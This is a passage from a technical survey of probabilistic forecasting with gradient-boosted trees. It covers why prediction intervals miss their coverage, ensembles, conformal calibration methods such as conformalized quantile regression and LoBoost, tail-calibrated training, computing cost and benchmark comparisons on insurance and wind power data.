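The outcomes in all three simulations were normal given the inputs, but the comparison did not include a boosted model that assumes a normal distribution. The results therefore show that the method is a good choice among flexible estimators, but not how much accuracy it loses compared with a model that correctly assumes a simple distribution.

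*TabResFlow* (2025) replaces the trees with a neural network that predicts the parameters of a normalizing flow made from monotone splines. Treeffuser keeps boosted trees but learns to generate samples instead of fitting a density.

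## Why intervals miss their stated coverage and how to correct them

Nominal 90% intervals from a boosted model often contain fewer than 90% of new outcomes, and sometimes more. *LoBoost* (Santos, Coscrato and colleagues, 2026) measured the coverage of NGBoost's 90% intervals on eleven datasets, averaging over 50 random splits of each. Coverage was below 90% on the five smallest datasets, falling to 83.2% on a dataset of 1,599 red wines, and above 90% on the six largest, reaching 94.9%.

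Choosing the wrong distribution family, as discussed in the last section, can make coverage too high or too low, and heavy tails may explain the excess coverage on the large datasets. Three other causes affect both parametric and quantile boosting: errors on the training data are smaller than errors on new data, intervals from a single fitted model leave out the error in the model itself, and the process that generates the data changes after training.

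### Small training errors and model error

If a model fits a leaf of five days exactly, the variance it estimates is one fifth too small on average, as the last section showed. For normally distributed demand, the resulting 90% interval covers only 75% of new days.

Dividing the sum of squared errors by four instead of five removes the bias in the variance but raises coverage only to 79%. The rest of the shortfall is model error. If the true standard deviation is 20, the mean of five days typically misses the true mean by 20/√5 = 8.9 units. The estimated standard deviation also has error, and a single predicted distribution doesn't account for either one.

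Quantile boosting has the same problem. In a leaf with ten training days, the 5% and 95% quantiles are the smallest and largest demand, so the interval contains all ten days. If a new day is ranked with them by demand, it is equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks, and nine of those are inside the interval. Coverage on new days is therefore 9/11, or 82%.

Boosted models pool more days than this, over hundreds of small steps, so their coverage usually falls short by less. Early stopping limits the first cause, and more data reduces both.

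### Ensembles

An ensemble estimates model error by training several models that differ by chance and comparing their forecasts. If each member predicts a mean and a variance, the variance of the combined forecast is

average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

Suppose four ensemble members predict means of 85, 95, 105 and 115 for tomorrow, each with a standard deviation of 20. Adding the variance of the means (125) to each member's variance (400) gives a combined variance of 525, or a standard deviation of 22.9. The 90% interval widens from 67.1–132.9 to 62.3–137.7. On a day that resembles many past days, the members would nearly agree and the interval would hardly change.

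The combined forecast is a mixture, so with quantile models the forecaster again has to average the members' distribution functions. Averaging the four 95% quantiles instead still gives 132.9, the same result as if the members agreed.

The simplest way to make the ensemble members differ is bagging, which trains each one on its own random sample of the rows. Another way is CatBoost's posterior sampling, which uses Langevin boosting from *SGLB* (2020). Langevin boosting adds random noise to the gradients so that repeated training runs end at different plausible models. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) shows that these models approximate draws from the posterior, the distribution over models given the data. It also proposes virtual ensembles, which take their members from different stages of one training run.

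Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested how well 17 methods, including bagged NGBoost and CatBoost's posterior sampling, rank inputs by model error. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes from random functions, so the correct answers were known. These functions were Gaussian processes (a standard model of random curves), sums of trees, or neural networks. The tree-based methods had an average rank of 9.0 when the true function was a sum of trees and 12.8 otherwise. Methods based on Gaussian processes did best.

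Wizgall and colleagues also trained the models on white wines and used the estimated model error to pick out red ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Bagged NGBoost scored 0.86 and CatBoost 0.80, while each wine's distance from the training data scored 0.98. When the red and white wines were at similar distances from the training data, the two ensembles fell to 0.52 and 0.54. Trees probably do poorly here because they predict a constant beyond their outermost splits, so the ensemble members can agree even far from the data.

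A single NGBoost model that predicts both noise and model error did not separate the two, since its two estimates ranked the inputs almost identically. Most of the methods also missed errors that the whole ensemble shares. For example, if the shop's data has no holiday flag, every member makes the same mistake on holidays.

The study evaluated rankings rather than coverage, so it doesn't show how much ensembles correct the intervals. A forecaster who needs intervals to achieve their stated coverage has to check them on data the models have not seen.

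### Conformalized quantile regression

Conformal calibration corrects the intervals using forecast errors on held-out data. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) applies it to quantile forecasts. The procedure for a 90% interval is as follows.

1. Split the data into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train models for the 5% and 95% quantiles on the training set only.
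3. For each held-out case, compute the score E = max(lower end − y, y − upper end). Outside the interval, E is the distance to the nearer end. Inside, it is minus that distance.
4. Sort the n scores and take the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
5. Subtract that score from the lower end and add it to the upper end of every new interval.

For the interval from 67.1 to 132.9, demand of 143 has a score of 10.1 and demand of 113 has a score of −19.9. With 99 held-out cases, the forecaster takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 5, tomorrow's interval widens to 62.1–137.9. If the original intervals were too wide, that score would be negative and the correction would narrow them.

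The proof depends on the rank of the new day's score among the 99 held-out scores. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest held-out score, which happens with probability 90/100. The argument holds however bad the quantile models are. The forecaster still needs enough held-out cases, because with only eight, the required score would be the ninth smallest, which doesn't exist, and only an infinitely wide interval would guarantee 90% coverage.

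On simulated data whose spread varied with the input, Romano and colleagues compared this method with the standard conformal method, which puts the same margin around every mean forecast. Both covered about 91% of outcomes, but the average interval width was 1.99 for the quantile method and 2.91 for the standard method. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that the quantile method typically gave tighter intervals than another method that combines conformal calibration with quantiles.

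Conformal calibration that uses one score for both ends of the interval controls only the total share of misses, not the share at each end. For the exponential product, the 90% interval from the best-fitting normal distribution covers more than 90% of days, and all its misses are above the upper end. Calibration moves both ends inward by 34.2. Demand then exceeds the upper end on 10% of days instead of 7.1%, so the shop runs out more often if it stocks to the upper end.

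Romano and colleagues also give a version that corrects each end separately. With 99 cases, the correction for the lower end is the 95th smallest value of (lower end − y), and the correction for the upper end is the 95th smallest value of (y − upper end). With enough held-out data, this version would move this interval to 5.1–299.6, the true 5% and 95% quantiles.

### Conformal calibration of parametric forecasts

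A parametric model predicts a standard deviation, so the score can be the absolute error divided by that prediction, |y − μ|/s. If the normal forecasts are correct, 90% of scores are below 1.645. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 1.9 and tomorrow's forecast has mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the 90% interval becomes 100 ± 1.9 × 20, or 62 to 138.

This is almost the same interval as before, but the two corrections treat other days differently. Dividing by s widens every interval by 15.5%. The quantile correction always moves each end outward by five units, so an interval for a predictable day with a standard deviation of 5 becomes 61% wider.

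Santos and colleagues held out a quarter of each dataset and used it to rescale NGBoost's intervals. The table shows coverage on four of the datasets, for a target of 90%.

| Dataset | Rows | NGBoost | NGBoost, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine | 1,599 | 83.2% | 90.1% |
| Airfoil noise | 1,503 | 88.3% | 90.3% |
| Bike rentals | 10,886 | 94.6% | 90.0% |
| Wave energy | 54,007 | 94.9% | 90.0% |

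Across all eleven datasets, the rescaled intervals covered between 89.9% and 90.3%.

Dividing by the standard deviation still produces intervals that are symmetric around the mean, which are a poor fit for a skewed family. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Distributional conformal prediction*, use the forecast's own probabilities instead. Their score is |F(y) − ½|, the distance between the PIT value F(y) and ½. For the example forecast, demand of 143 has a PIT value of 0.98 and a score of 0.48. If the forecasts are right, 90% of scores are below 0.45, which corresponds to an interval from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.

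If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 0.47, the forecaster uses the 3% and 97% quantiles of every new forecast. For a normal forecast with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the interval is 62.4–137.6. For an exponential forecast with mean 100, the interval widens from 5.1–299.6 to 3.0–350.7. Nearly all the extra width is in the upper tail, and the lower end stays above zero. For normal forecasts, the method gives the same intervals as dividing errors by the standard deviation, because both scores rank the cases identically. It therefore cannot correct the shape of a normal forecast for a product whose distribution is skewed.

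*Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) points out that conformalized quantile regression needs only the two quantiles for one chosen coverage, while this score needs the whole distribution but works for any coverage. A parametric model already provides the whole distribution. If the correction calls for the 97% quantile, a quantile model trained only at 5% and 95% can't supply it, so the forecaster must train more levels or assume a shape for the tail.

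### What the guarantee covers

Romano and colleagues prove that the corrected interval contains a new outcome with probability at least the target, 1 − α, if the n held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. If also no two scores are equal, the probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 91% for a 90% target and 99 held-out cases.

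This probability is an average over possible held-out sets. The long-run coverage from a single set of 99 cases varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, which falls to about one point with 999 cases.

Coverage is also an average over inputs. Suppose sales are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 30 on the one day in five that has a promotion and 15 on other days. An interval of ±30 around each day's mean covers 90% of all days, but 95% of ordinary days and only 68% of promotion days. Chernozhukov and colleagues found the same pattern in daily stock returns, where constant-width conformal intervals with a 90% target covered only about 50% of returns when volatility was high. Their own intervals covered close to 90% at every level of volatility.

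No method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input for every possible distribution unless some of its intervals are infinitely long. Forecasts that adapt to the input come close to 90% coverage at each input only where the model has learned the distribution well. A forecaster can make the weaker guarantee of 90% coverage within each of a fixed set of groups by correcting each group separately with its own held-out cases.

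### LoBoost

LoBoost, which Santos and colleagues propose, groups cases using a boosted model that predicts only the mean. Two cases belong to the same group if they fall into the same leaves in the first k trees. The algorithm follows the trees in order and keeps dividing a group while it has enough held-out cases, at least 50 in the experiments. It then merges any group that is too small with the group whose leaves are most similar. Each final group gets its own margin, the conformal quantile of its absolute errors. LoBoost requires no retraining.

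Compared with a single margin for all cases, LoBoost had a clearly lower interval score on seven of eleven datasets, tied on two and was worse on two. (The paper's text reports eight wins, but its results table shows a tie on white wine.) On medical spending data, the score fell from 96.1 to 73.7. In the worst strip of the input space that held at least 20% of the test cases, coverage rose from 65.7% to 82.6%.

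However, a conformal method that divides errors by a separate estimate of their size scored even better, at 66.8. The gap was wider on the largest dataset (241,600 rows), where this method scored 5.68 and LoBoost scored 9.57.

This weakness comes from the groups, because trees that predict the mean gain little by splitting on an input that changes only the spread, like the promotion flag in the earlier example. In a simulation, such an input received only 0.66% of the total gain, and LoBoost did only slightly better than a single margin. Parametric boosting grows separate trees for the spread, so dividing by its predicted standard deviation suits such data better.

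The guarantee for each group holds only if the forecaster fixes the groups before looking at the held-out data. The practical version of LoBoost uses the held-out inputs to decide when to stop dividing the groups, so its guarantee is only approximate, and is stronger for larger and more uniform groups.

### Why time series break the condition

Daily sales are not exchangeable, because demand drifts, seasons change, and a bad forecast on Monday often precedes another on Tuesday. If mean demand rises from 100 to 110 after training, the 90% interval from 67.1 to 132.9 covers only 86% of days, and most of the misses are above it. If instead the standard deviation rises from 20 to 30, coverage falls to 73%. A larger held-out set from the old period would not help, because it would only measure the old errors more precisely.

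Chernozhukov and colleagues prove approximate average coverage for time series, but only in long samples and under further conditions. A forecaster should hold out the latest days rather than a random sample. If the held-out days are random, the model trains on days next to them, so the held-out errors are too small.

One remedy is to recalibrate often on recent data. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron, 2024) does this every day for German and Spanish prices, using the last 28, 56, 91 and 182 days, and averages the four resulting distributions. Short windows follow changes quickly but are noisy. Even if nothing changes, the coverage of a 90% interval has a standard deviation of about five percentage points with 28 days and about two with 182.

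Another remedy keeps old cases but gives more weight to those that resemble the period being forecast. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) notes that these weights must not depend on the data. A weight that shrinks by 1% for each day of age meets that condition.

Adaptive conformal inference, from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), instead adjusts the target after each outcome. For a desired miss rate α, the forecaster builds the interval for day t as if the desired rate were a_t, and then updates it:

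a_{t+1} = a_t + c(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and c is a step size. With α = 0.1 and c = 0.01, a miss lowers a_t by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss. The method works with any of the scores above, because a_t only determines which held-out score to use.

Summing the updates over T days shows that the average miss rate differs from α by (a_1 − a_{T+1})/(cT). Since a_t never moves far outside the range 0 to 1, this difference shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever happens to demand. Starting from a_1 = 0.1, it is at most about 9 percentage points after 1,000 days with c = 0.01, and at most 2 with c = 0.05.

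A larger step also reacts faster but makes the intervals fluctuate more. Suppose the standard deviation rises from 20 to 30 and the held-out scores stay the same. The miss rate starts at 27%. With c = 0.01, it falls to about 19% after 40 days. With c = 0.05, the same fall takes about eight days.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) confirms that the usual corrections no longer apply if the data can change in arbitrary and unknown ways, and that the online method then guarantees only average coverage over the whole stream. Intervals that covered 90 days in a row and then missed the next ten would satisfy this guarantee, even if those ten days were the shop's Christmas season.

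### Calibrating the tails during training

Conformal calibration needs many held-out cases at extreme levels. A one-sided limit that demand should exceed on only 0.1% of days needs at least 999, and with exactly 999 the limit depends on the single largest score. Another approach is to change the training loss so that the model learns a better tail.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) defines tail calibration above a threshold t by two conditions. The average forecast probability of exceeding t must match how often outcomes exceed it. Among the outcomes above t, the values (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)) must also spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the demand forecast with a threshold of 132.9, this value is 0.68 when demand is 143. Forecasts with an even PIT histogram overall can still fail both conditions.

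They forecast wind speed three days ahead at 124 British weather stations and set the threshold at 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded. They compared three models trained on the CRPS with versions trained on one of two modified losses. The first loss adds a penalty for tail miscalibration, and the second adds a weighted CRPS, which counts only the part of the integral above the threshold. The table shows how much each measure changed when the added term had a weight of 5. Negative numbers are improvements.

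| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal, linear | tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| Truncated normal, linear | weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Truncated normal, neural network | tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Truncated normal, neural network | weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Neural network that generates samples | tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
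| Neural network that generates samples | weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

The 187% increase is large because the linear model was well calibrated overall to begin with. In absolute terms, the loss in overall calibration was smaller than the gain in the tail. Even so, the weighted CRPS achieved most of that gain with a much smaller loss in overall calibration.

Wessel and colleagues also trained each neural network 100 times from different random starting points. The CRPS and the overall calibration hardly varied, but the tail calibration varied widely, so neither measure could be used to identify the runs with poorly calibrated tails. Both added terms reduced the variation in tail calibration.

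None of these models uses boosted trees. The weighted CRPS should be easier to transfer to them because it is a sum over rows, so each row's gradient depends only on that row's forecast. The tail penalty compares the sorted values of all the extreme rows at once, so the gradient for one row also depends on the forecasts for the others.

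## Computing cost

Retraining every night, or training twenty models to form an ensemble, multiplies the computation needed for a single training run. The number of trees gives a first estimate of that computation. With 500 boosting rounds, a model of the mean alone needs 500 trees, and each extra parameter or quantile level adds another 500.

| Model | Outputs | Trees in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
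| Mean only | 1 | 500 |
| Normal family | 2 | 1,000 |
| Nine separate quantiles | 9 | 4,500 |
| Flow with 14 parameters | 14 | 7,000 |
| Nine quantiles in shared trees | 9 | 500, with nine values per leaf |

A tree shared across nine outputs replaces nine separate trees, but it takes more than a ninth of the computation. To score a split, the algorithm still needs the gradient sums on each side for every output, which is as many sums as the nine separate trees need. The shared tree saves computation by sorting the rows into leaves only once, and it saves storage by keeping only one set of splits.

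The count also covers only one training run. Comparing 20 settings with five-fold cross-validation takes 100 runs, or 100,000 trees for the normal family. Nine quantiles take 450,000 trees if each level gets its own search. *Probabilistic Gradient Boosting Machines for Large-Scale Probabilistic Regression* (Sprangers, Schelter and de Rijke, 2021) reports that the winner of the M5 competition's uncertainty track trained 126 LightGBM models, one for each combination of quantile and aggregation level.

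Separate quantile models have the advantage of training independently, so nine of them on nine machines finish in about the time one takes. In a model that fits a normal distribution, the two ensembles must synchronize after every round, because the gradient for the mean depends on the latest standard deviation and vice versa.

### What the count leaves out

The choice of library can affect computing time more than the number of trees does. In laptop tests by Chevalier and Côté, LightGBM took 20 seconds to run 1,000 rounds on 678,013 insurance policies, while XGBoost took 1,120 seconds.

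NGBoost also has to invert a Fisher information matrix for every row in every round. For the normal family the matrix is diagonal, so this takes two divisions. In general the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Duan and colleagues consider it minor because common families have one or two parameters and families with more than five are very rare. But the multivariate normal for ten products has 65, and inverting its matrix takes roughly 34,000 times as much work as inverting a general two-by-two matrix. For large datasets, Duan and colleagues suggest using a random sample of the rows in each round.

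Automatic differentiation, which XGBoostLSS uses, also adds work in every round.

At prediction time, the normal model adds up 1,000 leaf values and then gets any quantile from a formula, while nine quantile models add up 4,500 leaf values. Flows and mixtures need a numerical search for each quantile. Sampling is simple but produces a lot of data. Sprangers and colleagues' M5 test covered 3,049 products in one store over 28 days, or 85,372 forecasts, so drawing 1,000 samples for each would produce about 85 million numbers.

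### Probabilistic gradient boosting machines

Sprangers and colleagues' method, PGBM, grows a single ensemble and estimates a variance with little extra computation. It trains on squared error, like an ordinary model of the mean, but treats the value in each leaf as random. In the three-day leaf with demands of 90, 110 and 130 and a forecast of 100, the leaf value is +10, the average error. PGBM also stores the variance of the errors, 400, or a standard deviation of 20.

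Write a for the learning rate, and w and v for the mean and standard deviation stored in the leaf that a row falls into. Each tree then updates the forecast's mean m and standard deviation σ:

m ← m + a·w,

σ² ← σ² + a²v² − 2aρσv.

The constant ρ is an assumed correlation between one tree and the next. Without it, the variance would grow with every tree. If every leaf had a standard deviation of 20 and the learning rate were 0.1, the forecast's standard deviation would be 20 after 100 trees and 40 after 400. With a positive ρ, it levels off where the last two terms cancel, at

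σ = a·v / (2ρ).

For the same leaves, this gives 33 when ρ = 0.03, 20 when ρ = 0.05 and 14 when ρ = 0.07. Sprangers and colleagues found that the best ρ usually lay between 0.02 and 0.07. Their default is log₁₀(n)/100, where n is the number of training rows. Since ρ does not affect the mean, the forecaster can tune it on held-out data without retraining.

The distribution family can also be chosen after training. Sprangers and colleagues tried nine families, including the normal, Laplace, Gumbel and Student's t, on a validation set from each of ten datasets. The best few usually performed almost equally well. Choosing both the family and ρ this way improved the test CRPS by at most 3%.

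In exchange for this saving, PGBM estimates only a mean and a variance, so it cannot learn how skewness or tail weight depends on the inputs. It also chooses splits only to improve the mean prediction, so it would not split on a promotion flag that changes only the spread.

PyTorch computes PGBM's derivatives, which makes complicated losses practical. On the M5 data, Sprangers and colleagues trained on a weighted squared error that covered single products, categories, departments and the whole store. The CRPS for the store's daily total fell from 472 to 136, while the CRPS for single products rose from 0.77 to 0.93.

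Their timings for 2,000 rounds, in seconds, are below. The LightGBM column is for one model of the mean.

| Dataset | Rows | PGBM, graphics processor | PGBM, ordinary processor | NGBoost | LightGBM, mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 1,599 | 100 | 41 | 20 | 1 |
| Naval | 11,934 | 103 | 167 | 108 | 2 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 115 | 355 | 389 | 2 |
| Song years (MSD) | 515,345 | 136 | 3,645 | 6,628 | 12 |
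| Higgs | 10,500,000 | 316 | 32,200 | 46,744 | 135 |

PGBM was up to 148 times faster than NGBoost, mostly because it ran on a graphics processor, which NGBoost did not support. On an ordinary processor it was at most 1.8 times faster, and it was slower on the two smallest datasets. Sprangers and colleagues argue that LightGBM's times should be multiplied by the number of quantiles, but nine LightGBM models, one per quantile, would still take only about 108 seconds on the song data, less than PGBM on a graphics processor. PGBM was clearly faster only on the largest dataset, where it took 316 seconds and nine LightGBM models would take about 1,215.

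PGBM was more accurate than NGBoost, as measured by CRPS, on eight of eleven datasets. Part of the gap may come from the settings, since NGBoost used a learning rate of 0.01 and PGBM used 0.1. In März and Kneib's benchmark, NGBoost ranked slightly higher.

Brophy and Lowd (2022), in *Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees*, argue that PGBM's leaf statistics require too much computation as the number of leaves grows. Their method, IBUG, takes any trained model of the mean without changing how it is trained, finds the training rows that most often share a leaf with the new row, and estimates the spread from their outcomes. The forecaster can fit any continuous distribution to those outcomes, including one with no assumed family.

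Most of the computation moves to prediction. With 500 trees and 5,000 training rows in each leaf, one forecast takes 2.5 million additions. Brophy and Lowd found that LightGBM sometimes put more than half of a dataset in one leaf. Using only the first trees of the ensemble made prediction much faster with little loss of accuracy.

### The 2025 insurance comparison

Chevalier and Côté compared ten boosting algorithms on five datasets of claim counts (50,000 to 678,013 rows) and five of claim sizes (9,134 to 48,703 rows). For the timings, every algorithm ran for 1,000 rounds at depth five on the same laptop. The table gives training times in seconds for claim sizes, with the logarithm of the claim modeled as normal.

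| Algorithm | WorkComp (48,703 rows) | freMTPL (21,611) | BelgianMTPL (17,910) | pg15training (12,256) | Emcien (9,134) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, mean only | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| XGBoost, mean only | 21 | 5 | 15 | 18 | 4 |
| PGBM | 22 | 5 | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| XGBoostLSS | 46 | 16 | 36 | 41 | 9 |
| NGBoost | 495 | 38 | 46 | 121 | 66 |
| Cyclic boosting | 743 | 240 | 266 | 1,188 | 105 |

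Here the number of trees predicts running time well within one library. XGBoostLSS took 2.2 to 3.2 times as long as XGBoost for twice as many trees, and PGBM took about as long as XGBoost on four of the five datasets. Cyclic boosting was the slowest method in the table because it searches for the best constant in every leaf. XGBoostLSS with DART, which randomly drops earlier trees during training, was also slow, at 251 to 1,082 seconds.

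Models of claim counts took longer to train. On the 678,013 policies, fitting a negative binomial model took 54 minutes with XGBoostLSS, 2.4 hours with NGBoost and 4.5 hours with cyclic boosting. Adding the second parameter made training take 1.6 to 5.9 times as long as it did for a one-parameter Poisson model, depending on the algorithm and dataset.

The slower algorithms did not predict better. Chevalier and Côté measured how much each model reduced error relative to a constant forecast. For the logarithm of claim size, all four probabilistic algorithms in the table reduced error by about 29% to 30% on WorkComp and 48% to 49% on Emcien, but by less than 1% on freMTPL and BelgianMTPL, where the inputs are almost useless for predicting claim size. Cyclic boosting had the worst average rank, both for claim sizes on the log scale and for negative binomial counts.

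The next table shows the CRPS for the logarithm of claim size, with the coverage of the 95% interval in brackets. The study did not report coverage for PGBM. The models in the first two rows use the same standard deviation for every claim.

| Model | WorkComp | freMTPL | BelgianMTPL | pg15training | Emcien |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.625 (94.4%) | 0.665 (92.1%) | 0.807 (98.0%) | 0.674 (95.2%) | 0.221 (95.7%) |
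| XGBoost, mean only | 0.592 (93.8%) | 0.779 (37.3%) | 1.133 (6.8%) | 0.816 (33.5%) | 0.263 (98.7%) |
| PGBM | 0.746 | 0.803 | 1.146 | 0.865 | 0.238 |
| XGBoostLSS | 0.573 (89.8%) | 0.659 (92.2%) | 0.816 (95.3%) | 0.672 (94.6%) | 0.187 (93.9%) |
| NGBoost | 0.580 (93.8%) | 0.658 (91.5%) | 0.805 (97.8%) | 0.673 (94.3%) | 0.189 (93.0%) |
| Cyclic boosting | 0.578 (88.6%) | 0.663 (88.7%) | 0.860 (82.6%) | 0.675 (93.2%) | 0.188 (78.7%) |

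Chevalier and Côté report that the probabilistic algorithms gave much better intervals than the models of the mean. But XGBoost's 6.8% coverage on BelgianMTPL is hard to accept as a fair result. XGBoost explained only 0.5% of the variation in that dataset, so its errors should have nearly the same standard deviation as those of the linear model, whose intervals covered 98%. XGBoost's fitted standard deviation must have been about twenty times too small, which suggests an error in how the study computed it.

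The linear model is a better reference. XGBoostLSS had a CRPS 15% lower than the linear model's on Emcien and 8% lower on WorkComp, and the two were within about 1% of each other on the other three datasets. XGBoostLSS and NGBoost fit BelgianMTPL poorly despite good 95% coverage, as their 50% intervals covered only 28% and 29% of claims.

PGBM did worse than the linear model on every dataset, probably because its formula made the predicted standard deviations too small. The study trained its models with a learning rate of 0.01. If it kept the default ρ, about 0.042 for BelgianMTPL, the predicted standard deviation would level off at 0.01/(2 × 0.042), or 12%, of the true one. For normal data, that raises the CRPS by about 30%, and PGBM's CRPS was 22% to 40% higher than XGBoostLSS's. Tuning ρ on held-out data would probably have removed most of the gap with almost no extra computation.

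With a gamma family and one shape parameter for all claims, XGBoost's 95% intervals covered between 93% and 97% of claims on every dataset. Training a second ensemble for the shape parameter usually added little. NGBoost's CRPS was within 1% of XGBoost's on four datasets and 10% better on Emcien.

Chevalier and Côté's evidence does not support their conclusion that, for claim counts, one dispersion for all policies fits better than a dispersion that varies with the inputs. If the conclusion held, training the second ensemble would waste computing time. They turned each outcome into a residual (a PIT value adjusted for counts), computed the CRPS of a uniform distribution at that residual, and took the lowest average as the best. But evenly spread residuals have an expected score of 1/6, or 0.1667, and lower averages mean that the residuals bunch around 0.5, as they do when forecasts are too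 wide. On BelgianMTPL, XGBoostLSS scored 0.1667 and LightGBM with a single dispersion scored 0.1649. XGBoostLSS scored closer to 1/6 than LightGBM on four of the five datasets.

### Parallel gradient boosting

Shared trees still need gradient sums for every level. *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions* avoids this by choosing each tree's splits from one level's gradients. It writes the update in each round as h(x)·β, where h is an ordinary tree with one output and β is a vector with one entry per level. Every row moves in the same direction β, by a distance that depends on its inputs. Finding the best h and β together would take many tree fits, so the algorithm picks a provisional direction first:

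1. It starts each level at that quantile of all the outcomes.
2. In each round, it draws one level at random, with equal probabilities.
3. It computes the pinball gradients for that level only and fits one tree to them.
4. It keeps the tree's splits and finds, for every level, the step that most reduces that level's pinball loss. The software does this separately in each leaf.
5. It multiplies the steps by the learning rate and adds them to the forecasts.

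In the earlier example of a leaf with ten days, one tree with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the 95% forecast from 110 to 112 and leave a median forecast of 100 unchanged.

Because each round draws a level at random, any level can determine the splits. For example, a round that draws the 95% level can split on a promotion flag that changes only the spread, and all levels then use that split.

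The software can also compute the steps from a random sample of the rows in a leaf. The paper's experiments used 256 rows, which is too few to estimate very high quantiles well, since the largest of 256 outcomes is typically near the 99.6% quantile.

The paper proves that the training loss converges to the lowest value that sums of the chosen trees can reach. The proof makes several assumptions:

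- The loss is a sum of separate terms, one per output, and each term is convex and smooth.
- For every available tree, the same tree with its sign reversed is also available.
- The trees' outputs are bounded, and so are all the predictions that fit the training data at least as well as the starting model.
- The algorithm finds the best tree in each round and returns to every output again and again.

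Quantile regression violates the smoothness assumption because the gradient of the pinball loss jumps at the outcome. In practice, tree-growing algorithms also search greedily, so they may miss the best tree. The theorem therefore supports the general approach but does not cover its main use. It also gives no rate of convergence and no guarantee about performance on new data.

On the baseball salary data, XGBoost took over 50 times as long to fit 128 quantiles as to fit one, while parallel boosting took hardly longer to fit several tens of quantiles than to fit one. The two methods had similar errors. A second test used ten medical datasets, 50 quantile levels and 100 rounds, with the learning rate tuned for each method. Parallel boosting again had errors close to XGBoost's and trained far faster. A greedy version, which tried every level in each round and kept the best, was much slower and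 no more accurate.

These tests compared parallel boosting with XGBoost's separate trees, and the paper appeared the month before XGBoost 3.4.0 completed support for shared trees for quantiles. The datasets were also small, with at most 5,875 rows. Including tuning, parallel boosting took 4 seconds on 2,231 rows and 46 seconds on 5,875 rows, so its speed on millions of rows is still unknown.

### How many quantiles make another method cheaper

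The table below gives the smallest number of quantile levels at which each method takes less computing than separate quantile models. The middle column is based on the number of trees. The last column is based on the measured training times above, divided by the time for one model of the mean.

| Method | Separate quantile models in | Levels, by tree count | Levels, by measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
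| Normal family, XGBoostLSS | XGBoost | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Normal family, XGBoostLSS | LightGBM | 3 | 5 to 21 |
| Normal family, NGBoost | LightGBM | 3 | 16 to about 550 |
| PGBM, ordinary processor | XGBoost | 2 | 2 |
| PGBM, graphics processor | LightGBM | 2 | 3 on 10.5 million rows, 12 on 515,345, over 50 on smaller data |
| Parallel boosting | XGBoost | 2 | not measured |

For a flow with 14 parameters, the count gives 15 levels, but the run times in März and Kneib's benchmark suggest several hundred.

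The measured thresholds are probably somewhat too high, because a quantile model that resets its leaf values takes longer to train than a model of the mean. They are also based on equal numbers of rounds and a single tuning run for each method, and would fall further if every quantile level needed its own tuning search. Because the thresholds are based on total computing, a team with a spare processor for each level may still get its forecasts sooner from separate models.

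A dense grid of quantile levels may also be unnecessary. In simulations of distributions with up to six peaks, parallel boosting improved as the grid grew to about 20 levels, but hardly beyond that. If the shop needs only the 95% quantile to decide how much to stock, a single quantile model uses 500 trees, half as many as the normal family.

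## Direct comparisons on forecasting data

März and Kneib's 2022 benchmark and Chevalier and Côté's insurance comparison tested parametric methods but not quantile boosting. Five studies from 2024 to 2026 compare parametric boosting, in each case NGBoost, with methods that assume no distribution family, using data on wind power, retail sales, electricity prices, hospital stays and deaths in armed conflict. NGBoost generally did well when its distribution family suited the outcome and badly otherwise, although differences in tree size, tuning and inputs explain part of several performance gaps.

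### Wind power in Belgium

In *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles*, Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2026) forecast the hourly output of all nine Belgian offshore wind farms (399 turbines, more than 2 gigawatts of capacity) one day ahead. They trained the models on data from 2021 to 2023 and tested them on data from 2024. The inputs came from five weather forecasts for a single point in the middle of the zone.

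The study compared NGBoost with a normal distribution, conformalized quantile regression with XGBoost, a Gaussian process that assumes a normal distribution, and Treeffuser, which uses boosted trees to generate random samples of the outcome. Each model was tuned with 25 random settings, and the CRPS was approximated from seven quantiles between 5% and 95%. The errors in the table are percentages of a farm's capacity, averaged over the nine farms.

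| | Gaussian process | NGBoost, normal | Conformalized quantiles | Treeffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all hours | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| CRPS, wind too weak to start the turbines | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| CRPS, wind between starting speed and full power | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| CRPS, wind strong enough for full power | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Mean absolute error, all hours | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
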